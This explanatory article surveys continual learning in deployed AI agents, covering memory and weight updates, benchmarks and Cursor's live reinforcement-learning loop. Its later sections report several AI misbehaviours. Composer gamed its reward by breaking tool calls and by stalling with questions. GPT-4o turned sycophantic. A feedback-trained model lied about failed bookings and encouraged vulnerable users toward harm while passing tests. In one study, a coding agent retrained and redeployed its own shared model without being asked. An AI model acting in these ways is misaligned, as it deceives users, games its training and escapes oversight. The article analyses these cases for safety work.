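# Continual learning in deployed AI agents, and the risks of learning from simulation and reality together

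## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning

In a deployed AI agent, continual learning means that experience after release changes the agent in a lasting way. A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that takes actions over several steps, such as a program that reads a codebase, edits files and runs the tests, or a robot arm that sorts parcels. Companies mostly finish training these agents before release, ship a fixed version and replace it some months later. Agents that improve from their own use have recently become a business idea as well as a research topic. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups with some version of this idea at their core.

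### One coding agent over six months

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Suppose CodeBot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns what it reads into what it does. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action, such as opening a file, changing a line, or asking the user a question.

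Agents of this kind get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the developers' software scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights so that actions followed by a high score become more likely. The score is the reward. In the simplest case, where each action gets its own score, training looks for weights θ that raise

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)],

which is the average reward R over the situations s that the agent meets and the actions a that its policy picks in them.

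Before release, the agent practices in a simulator, meaning any artificial stand-in for the real environment. A coding agent's simulator is typically a copy of a software project on a machine where mistakes do no harm. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues build Composer, the coding agent of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they report that such copies simulate the computer very well but the user much less well, and that the user is the hardest part of the environment to model.

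Developers usually train an agent, freeze its weights, test it, release it, and later replace it with a new version. Say that CodeBot's training ends in January. The developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which passes testing because it refuses to write malware and writes secure code by default. They release that checkpoint with its weights frozen. When a new programming library comes out in March, CodeBot's weights contain no information about it. One user corrects the same mistake a hundred times, but CodeBot repeats it in every new session. Meanwhile, the developers gather feedback, train and test a second version, and replace the first one with it.

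If CodeBot keeps learning over the same six months, it passes the same tests in January, but each time a developer accepts or rejects a suggestion, that response contributes to a change in its weights. By April it may well have learned the new library from its users, and the hundred corrections may have had some effect. By July its weights differ from the ones the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes two other changes that could have happened by then. In one, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. In the other, users who push back on a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. Both are thought experiments, so they show only that ordinary use could cause such changes without an attack.

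Cursor runs something close to the second version. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described a loop that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current Composer checkpoint, turns them into rewards, and uses those to adjust all the weights. The new checkpoint goes live if a set of tests shows no serious regression. Each round takes about five hours, so users can work with several different checkpoints in one day. Unlike in CodeBot's loop, each change to the weights must pass these tests before it reaches users.

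### Three places where learning can happen

An agent can learn after release without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, contrasts two meanings of continual learning. In the older one, a neural network's weights adapt to a sequence of tasks or to shifting data. The wider meaning, for agents, is that an agent uses records of its interactions, along with feedback, to update its weights, the persistent state of its harness, or both. The harness is the software around the model, and it holds things like notes, instructions and tools.

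Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), divide the field into three levels according to where the change takes place.

- **Learning within a session.** The agent accumulates information in its context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. A developer tells CodeBot at nine in the morning that the team never uses a certain function, and CodeBot avoids it until the session closes. Then the information is gone.
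- **Learning through an external store.** The agent writes to something outside the model, such as a notes file or a memory database, and reads it again in later sessions. The weights stay as they were. Memory features in commercial chatbots work this way.
- **Learning through changed weights.** Experience alters the system's own parameters, and the alteration persists across sessions. The level also covers changes to the agent's architecture, for instance to how its component models connect.

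A product can combine all three. The second and third can run separately for each user, so that the users' agents diverge, or centrally, so that one person's sessions affect everybody else's agent.

The same paper puts the distinction in a formula. Let z stand for everything the system carries after turn t of session s: earlier messages, stored memories, and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z always keeps its starting value, so the same question gives the same distribution for every user on every day. By that strict standard, a chatbot that remembers a user's name from last week is not frozen, even if its weights haven't changed. The debate over freezing is mainly about weights, though people on both sides often don't say so.

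One of the three levels, learning within a session, does not fit the plain definition of continual learning as lasting change. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it anyway because, as at the other two levels, the system learns while in use, along a path that its experience shapes. They exclude new versions that a provider releases because, in their view, these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. Cursor's loop is therefore a borderline case, since each Composer checkpoint is formally a new release. Counting it makes more practical sense, because users' activity changes the weights within hours and anyone testing Composer has to keep up with those changes.

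Keeping notes is cheaper than updating an agent's weights, and a person can read them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* uses a saxophone analogy to argue that notes are not always enough. A student who has never played tries the instrument once, writes down what she noticed and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries once and adds to them. However many students do this, the notes will never let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to go into the brain. The analogy is persuasive for skills but much weaker for facts, since a language model can follow a team's naming convention as soon as it reads one line in a notes file.

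Companies have been slower to adopt the third level than demand would suggest. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) noted that Cursor already updated Tab, its code-completion model, several times a day, but that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Six months later, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still described language models as largely static. It attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new can cause it to lose much of its earlier ability.

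### The case for never stopping

The fullest recent argument for learning after release is *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a June 2026 position paper by Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, wait until its performance has dropped too low, and retrain. They adopt a definition from earlier work by Abel and colleagues, under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. This definition doesn't specify how the agents should learn.

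Suppose an agent's policy is a small network with 64 adjustable numbers, and each round of training moves them by some step size. If the step size shrinks to zero, the numbers settle and the search for a better policy ends. If it never reaches zero, the search continues for as long as the agent runs. Settling does no harm when the agent can reach the best policy. A program that has solved checkers, for example, has nothing left to learn. The argument for continual learning is that most real environments are too large for that. No policy that the agent can represent, or find with the time and computing power it has, is the best one everywhere, so a good agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the environment it is in.

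An agent faces four sources of change after release. First, its own actions alter what it meets next. A recommendation system shifts its users' tastes, and a ride-hailing service that sends a driver across town moves that driver away from the next passenger. Second, the surroundings change independently of the agent, as seasons turn, markets move and robot joints wear. Third, people change what they want from the agent, through new regulations, new priorities or updated safety rules. Finally, the agent runs into situations that its finite training did not include. The dangerous ones are rare events with very bad outcomes, which an agent may treat as impossible.

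Most of the practical evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing a model to get the data for the next update. Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system that updated its estimates from live results. Behdin and colleagues report more than $30 million a year in additional revenue and better pickup times. Lyft's team first ran switchback experiments, which alternate the old and new policies in live operation to compare their effects, and admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

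These gains from real use are large, but they do not isolate the benefit of continual learning. Part of Tab's improvement might have come from training once on live data and then freezing the model. The paper's own toy problem, a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, gives a cleaner comparison. The frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while the learning policy keeps its performance. This is a fair demonstration of how continual learning can help, though the simulation was designed to require it.

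The paper also concludes from the four sources that a fixed policy does not stay as safe as it was when tested, because the conditions it was tested for no longer hold. Either the policy degrades or people have to step in and retrain it, and both carry risks. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement, seemingly the ideal case for a fixed policy, loses accuracy as its joints wear. The claim covers only what the paper calls measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward signal remains available after release. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home gets sporadic feedback at best, and a failing sensor can corrupt the signal entirely.

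### The case for freezing

When a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out, the procedure depends on the public using the same model that was tested. Once the weights change with use, the institute's report describes a model that is no longer in use. It also becomes harder to find the cause of an accident, which may lie in the original training, the learning since, or an interaction of the two. An agent that can forget old abilities can also forget the safety training that taught it to refuse harmful requests and stay within its authority, since the same weights hold both. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* adds that malicious users can deliberately cause the same loss by feeding the agent data chosen to corrupt it.

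Engineers in older fields settled long ago on freezing their systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. But many companies build their agents on a language model that another firm maintains and may update without asking them, so they may be unable to freeze the configuration they tested.

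Freezing an agent does not by itself make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on how a capable agent's pursuit of a badly specified goal can end in disaster, leaves to future work the question of when frozen systems are safe. Freezing does give people a chance to find an agent's faults before they rely on it, and some assurance that those faults will not change.

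The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Defenders of freezing expect to replace the model every few months. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is itself a way of learning, and they want continual learners to run with constant monitoring and a fallback policy. The camps still disagree about whether the agent or its developers should decide when the weights change, and whether anyone should test the result before it reaches users. The right choice may well differ from one agent to the next, depending on how fast the agent's surroundings change compared with how long a serious test takes, and on how far the developers can trust the reward. Five hours is enough for Composer's automated tests, but it is hard to see how a team of experts could test whether a model provides help with biological weapons in that time.

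An update cycle, whether it takes five hours or six months, has the same steps:

1. Choose what may change: the context, the stored memory or the weights.
2. Turn experience into a training signal.
3. Decide how much simulated experience to mix with the real.
4. Train on the new material without erasing old abilities.
5. Check that safe conduct and goals have survived.
6. Release the update, or withdraw it.
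7. Meet the legal duties that come with a product that has changed.

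## Choosing what the agent may change: context, stored memory or weights

When a developer tells CodeBot that her team has stopped using a certain logging function, the correction can stay in the context, go into a stored memory, or be added to the data for the next round of training. This choice determines how long the correction lasts, who else it affects and whether anyone can find it again.

Keeping what the agent has learned in the context is easiest, since no other user sees it and nobody has to delete it. But the model has to process the accumulated text every time it answers, and a long enough history no longer fits in the context.

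The developer can also remove a stored note, though a copy may survive in any summary that CodeBot has written since. Her colleagues' agents will follow the note only if they share the store. The difficulty is retrieving the right note at the right moment. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the context window. Neural networks face a similar trade-off in training, between keeping what they have learned (stability) and learning something new (plasticity), and moving the learning into a memory store does not remove that trade-off.

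Weights suit skills, as in the saxophone analogy, and storing something in them doesn't make later answers more expensive. But training is expensive, and afterwards nobody can identify which weights hold the correction about the logging function, or delete it like an entry in stored memory. The developers can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything else the model has learned since. If customers share one set of weights, teams that still use the old function get the change too.

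### Bounded and legible updates

An update is bounded if developers can say beforehand which of the agent's answers it might affect. A note that CodeBot loads only for one project is bounded. Ordinary training is unbounded, because adjusting the weights for one kind of question can alter the answers to any other. An update is legible if a person can read it and roughly predict its effect, and opaque if the only way to learn its effect is to run the agent.

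The number of weights changed does not bound the effect on a model's behavior. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-weight model with strong random noise, and the model's accuracy on unseen math problems fell from 58.5% to zero.

Legible updates can also do harm if the agent applies them to the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs code and stores what it learns as short written skills, each of which must first pass a test. An unrestricted version drew on all its skills for every task, while a restricted version drew only on skills from the same family of tasks. Over 27 runs, the restricted version scored on average 0.063 higher than the unrestricted one and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The unrestricted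 version therefore scored about 0.008 lower than the agent that never updated its memory.

### What agents gain from remembering

An agent may do better on its tenth task than on its first because it has learned something or because the tenth task was easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by running each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem.

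The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each task has hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The database has deliberately cryptic names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

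The normalized gain is

gain = (r_experienced − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where the first two rewards are averages with and without experience, and r_max is the highest average reward possible. Say an agent saves 20% of its budget from a fresh start and 40% with experience, and the maximum is 100%. It has captured 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the improvement open to it. The best system in the benchmark did about that well.

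| How the agent keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 20.1% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | – | – |
| ACE, a playbook of lessons updated after each problem | 8.6% | – | – |

The scores reported by Asawa and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. Mem0 tied with the plain history on GPT-5.4, the notepad came out ahead on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the margins of error are wide (9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history). The playbook looks like poor value, at $62.80 a run against $18.40 for the plain history. Agents often kept acting on early mistakes after feedback had exposed them, and no system learned much on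 the epidemiology task.

Even a clear gain in performance does not show what caused it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experienced agent may carry its conversation history, the state of its tools and a memory store all at once. To attribute the gain to the memory store, researchers also need to compare the agent with one that simply keeps the full history, and with one that gets the same amount of computing.

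The order and choice of tasks also matter. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built compositional streams, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. They compared these with naive streams, which don't guarantee this, in coding, online research and language reasoning. The naive streams barely distinguished between memory designs, while the compositional streams showed much more clearly which designs learned well from new experience. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which chains 100 related subtasks in each of five domains, found that gains varied widely between models and domains.

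An agent's memory may help less in an office than buyers expect, because nobody arranges office work so that each task builds on the last. CodeBot's memory will probably help most where its users do similar work in the same codebase every week.

### When the weights have to change

Neither Asawa's team nor Shu's tested weight updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared them with the alternatives, testing eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two methods rewrite the text that the model reads before each task, two fine-tune the weights on examples, two use reinforcement learning, and two compress material into a small add-on or a temporary change to the weights. The best method depended on what had changed.

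In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each new domain. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised finance performance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when the biology stage began. Self-distillation, a form of fine-tuning that trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers toward those of its previous version, did best. It was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three domains.

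Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to collect facts that had changed and facts that had not. After three updates, the self-distilled model's score on the unchanged facts had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same question against each other, gained 1.6 points on average without the same damage.

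Self-distillation again did best on slow trends. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose from a baseline near 50% to about 62%, while GRPO and the methods that rewrite instructions made it worse. Few later years were left to test on by the end of the sequence, so the 62% figure is based on limited evidence.

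In the last test, the agent's own actions changed its environment. For example, it might have to create a label in a copy of Gmail, rename it, then apply the renamed label to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Both kinds of update helped, but the models differ too much to tell from these results which kind works better.

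The two methods that limited weight changes most tightly did the least damage to unchanged facts, but they were also the least useful for adding new ones, of which the model learned hardly any. One method undoes its changes after every input, and the other trains a small separate component and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings. That seems right for new skills, at least for a model this small. The case is weaker for facts. Looking up a fact in a store when a question called for it would have been a fairer comparison with training, but none of the eight methods did this. GEPA put the new facts into instructions that the model read before every question, whether or not they were relevant.

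### A model that edits its own weights

Changing the weights normally takes a training run. Fan and colleagues instead had Qwen3.5, an open language model, write the changes itself. The model starts with its graded answers to practice math problems. At each turn it can run code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with the old and new weights side by side, or inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks ordinary training and edits to the input and output layers.

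In one session with the 27-billion-weight version, about 80% of the practice answers ran out of space before finishing, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states on 20 answers that had finished with those on 20 that had not, and took the direction u between the two averages. It then changed two matrices in the eighth layer by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W,

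which weakens by 5% whatever the matrix W writes along that direction. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The larger gain came after the researchers had the software test each edit once, on problems kept aside, before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points, and another raised it by 4.0. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

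The winning edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of one type. Fewer answers then ran out of space. The edit seems to have made the model ramble less without teaching it any new mathematics.

Smaller versions of the model failed. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion version also tried random noise, and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

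People can reverse such edits like a commit, a saved change in a software project, as Fan and colleagues argue. They also argue that people can read the edits, but knowing that someone added 0.5 to a bias tells an engineer very little about which answers will change, so the edit is still opaque in practice. The paper recommends that a person confirm every self-made model before use, after tests of both its safety and its skill.

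### Who may start an update

Those researchers asked the model to edit itself, but the AI security company Irregular found in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) that a coding agent may do so without being asked. Irregular ran two copies of an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into a made-up query language and at first got every test query wrong.

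Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training. The agent traced the fault to the model that ran both the application and future copies of the agent, fine-tuned it, and replaced the original with the new version.

More capable models were more likely to propose fine-tuning. Agents were also more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

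Fine-tuning is a standard way to improve a model, so this repair was sensible from the agent's point of view, but it can also cause unwanted changes. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another case, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that ran on the shared model. A botched edit like the one to the 9-billion-weight model would be even worse in such a system, because it would break the agent that might have repaired it.

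Irregular recommends controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of the task and on how the new model is evaluated and approved. The agent in the experiment could both train a model and deploy it. Developers can separate those permissions, for instance by letting an agent prepare a new checkpoint in a separate workspace but allowing only a person to deploy it. An agent that uses another company's model service, with no access to the weights, cannot make this kind of change.

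### Matching the update to the change

A deployed agent can learn most of what it needs without changing its weights. The table pairs each kind of change with the least powerful update likely to handle it. Where no experiment has settled the choice, the table lists the update that affects the fewest other answers.

| What has changed | Least powerful update | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task in hand | Context | The instruction expires with the session |
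| A lasting preference of one user or team | A note in that user's or team's own store | A person can read and delete it, and no one else gets it |
| A fact about the world | A corrected entry that the agent looks up when needed | Judgment; the eight-method comparison included no such lookup |
| The layout of one database or codebase | The full history while it fits, then stored notes | Up to 25.4% of the possible gain in Asawa and colleagues' tests |
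| A procedure for one recurring family of tasks | A tested skill that the agent retrieves only for that family | 0.063 better than one shared memory |
| A fault in the software around the model | A change to that software | A clear fix there made Irregular's agents less likely to propose retraining |
| A skill in a new domain | New weights, held close to the previous version | Only self-distillation kept all three domains at or above their starting level |
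| A slow, noisy trend | New weights, held close to the previous version | About 62% on later years, from few data |
| A general fault, such as answers that never finish | A small edit to the weights, tested on reserved problems and approved by a person | 6.6 points in the best of eight sessions |

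## Turning live use into a training signal

When a developer deletes code that CodeBot has just written, she gives its makers useful information, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. The makers have to decide which of her reactions to record, how to score them, and which checkpoint the scores can be used to train. A mistake in any of these decisions can teach the agent to do something other than help her.

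### From a session to a new checkpoint

The Composer loop that Jackson and colleagues describe runs in five steps.

1. Software in the Cursor editor records how developers respond to the current checkpoint. Most tasks are still short, so a response usually arrives within an hour of the edit.
2. Data pipelines turn these responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the weights. Users' reactions are a noisy signal, so each adjustment needs a large batch of sessions.
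4. The new checkpoint goes through automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the checkpoint passes, Cursor serves it through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. Those users' sessions supply the next batch.

The second step takes the most judgment, and Cursor has said little about it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward used in its main training. He said that in the live loop, Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

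Cursor has been more open about Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion is worth

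0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model never receives the threshold as an instruction. It learns from the three rewards to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely, and this is how Tab came to make fewer suggestions with a higher acceptance rate.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor measured the loop's effect with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards. If so, their improvement shows that training increased what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

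Live training can't turn a bad agent into a good one because, as Cassano points out, people stop using a bad model and it then gets no feedback. Cursor therefore first teaches Composer to reason and call tools in simulated environments, then refines it using users' reactions.

### Why the data has to come from the current checkpoint

Releasing a new checkpoint every few hours looks hasty, but the mathematics of the method favors it. A result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights θ to raise the average reward J(θ):

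∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action a in situation s. For each recorded action, the training software computes the change to the weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results.

The average is correct only if the actions come from the policy being trained. After one update, the existing logs contain the previous checkpoint's choices. To get on-policy data, meaning experience from the current version, Cursor has to release that version and record what happens when people use it. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect training on older data to be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it still improves the result.

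An invented example shows how old logs can mislead. Suppose January's CodeBot edits code in 80% of sessions and asks the user a question in the other 20%. Sessions with edits score 0.5 on average and sessions with questions score 0.2, so the logged average is 0.44. A newer checkpoint edits in 40% of sessions and asks in 60%. Its true average is 0.32, but the old logs still give 0.44.

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Edits get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and questions get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The corrected average is

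0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.32,

which is right. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the policy that produced the data the logging policy, and notes that its probabilities correspond to what statisticians call propensities, the chances that a given person receives a given treatment. Medical researchers who compare two drugs from hospital records have a similar problem, because doctors may give the stronger drug to sicker patients.

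This correction works poorly for long sessions, because the weights for each action are multiplied together. A coding session might take 50 turns. If the new checkpoint is 10% more likely than the old one to take each logged action, the session's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.005. A few sessions then dominate the result. Engineers can cap the weights, but that brings back some of the original error. Weighting also can't recover the reward for an action the old checkpoint never took.

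The probabilities themselves can also be wrong. Composer 2 sends each token through only a few of its component networks. Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, gave the example of eight out of 384 in the Sequoia Capital interview. Rounding differences between the software that serves the model and the software that trains it can send the same token to different networks. The two programs then give different probabilities for the same token, even though they run the same checkpoint. One remedy is for the serving software to record which networks it used, so that training uses the same ones.

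In simulation, Cursor runs practice and training at the same time and tolerates slightly stale data. Keeping data fresh in the live loop uses up computing time, and Cassano says processors there sit idle for long periods.

Companies can also train another model on the logs. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with codebases and tools. A model that only imitates logged sessions needs no importance weights, but it will also learn the earlier agents' mistakes unless someone filters them out.

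### Composer's two reward hacks

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's live training.

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Occasionally it writes a broken call that the software cannot execute. Cursor originally left examples with broken calls out of the training data, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. As a result, it learned to write broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail.

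Some made-up numbers show why this paid. Say that success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a discarded call counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, trying is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The agent therefore gets a higher expected reward by breaking the call whenever p is below 0.5. Suppose it faces 100 tasks, half with a 90% chance of success and half with a 30% chance. If it tries them all, it solves 60 on average and earns an average reward of 0.2 per task. If it breaks its calls on the harder half, its average reward doubles to 0.4 per task, but it solves only 45 tasks for users, a quarter fewer.

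Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them, because every failed attempt makes valid calls less likely in similar situations and the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the made-up scheme, a broken call would score −1, so trying, which scores 2p − 1 on average, would be better for any p above zero. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed this hack.

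Cursor caught the second problem through monitoring. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its reward while a clarifying question could not. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Asking is often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the function. It hasn't published the new version.

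In both hacks, the agent exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Tab also gets a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, but this does no harm because the programmer just keeps typing. If a developer asks Composer to fix a bug and it does nothing, the bug is still there.

The opposite mistake is to reward unusable work. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, trained small office assistants whose tasks included producing Word documents. An assistant could save plain text under a Word file name, and a grader that checked only the text would still give it partial credit. In one training run without a check on file formats, the reward collapsed after 40 steps. When the researchers scored every missing or malformed file zero, the reward kept rising.

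### Do real users catch a cheating agent?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. An agent that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward must capture what users want.

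OpenAI's experience in April 2025 counts against relying on user feedback as a training signal. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with changes that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

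An added reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the honest answer earns 1 − 0.6w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 4/9. However, OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the ratings. It called its assessment early and suspected that several changes had combined, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

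Automated tests before release found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to launch based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

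Real users helped expose the fault within days, but their ratings had probably helped cause it. The A/B test had also given a misleading result, and Cursor uses the same kind of test to measure Composer's progress.

A fault that affects only a few people could last much longer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, another model rated its replies as a user would, and training made the well-rated replies more likely.

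In one setting, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, it told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, people asked for therapy-style advice about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them to act on those urges. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

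The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognize them from details in their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test might even count such a model as an improvement. If it gains one point of reward from each of the 2% and treats everyone else as before, its average reward rises by 0.02.

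The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behavior, even in runs where they made up as much as 75% of the training data, although the model did better on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. When asked to write out its reasoning, a trained model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

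The researchers simulated these users and set them up to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but don't measure how common they are. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, developed the same problems.

Cursor's claim is most plausible where users can see what the agent did and judge it before the reward is calculated. Much of a coding agent's work meets this condition, since a developer soon notices if a program won't start. But a security hole may take months to surface, too late to affect a reward based on the first hour. Developers also don't read every tool call, which makes possible the kind of deception that Williams and colleagues found in the booking task. Cursor found the second hack because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Teams that train agents on live use need several such measures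 outside the reward, broken down by type of user, because an average can hide harm to 2% of users.

### When feedback comes late, or only once

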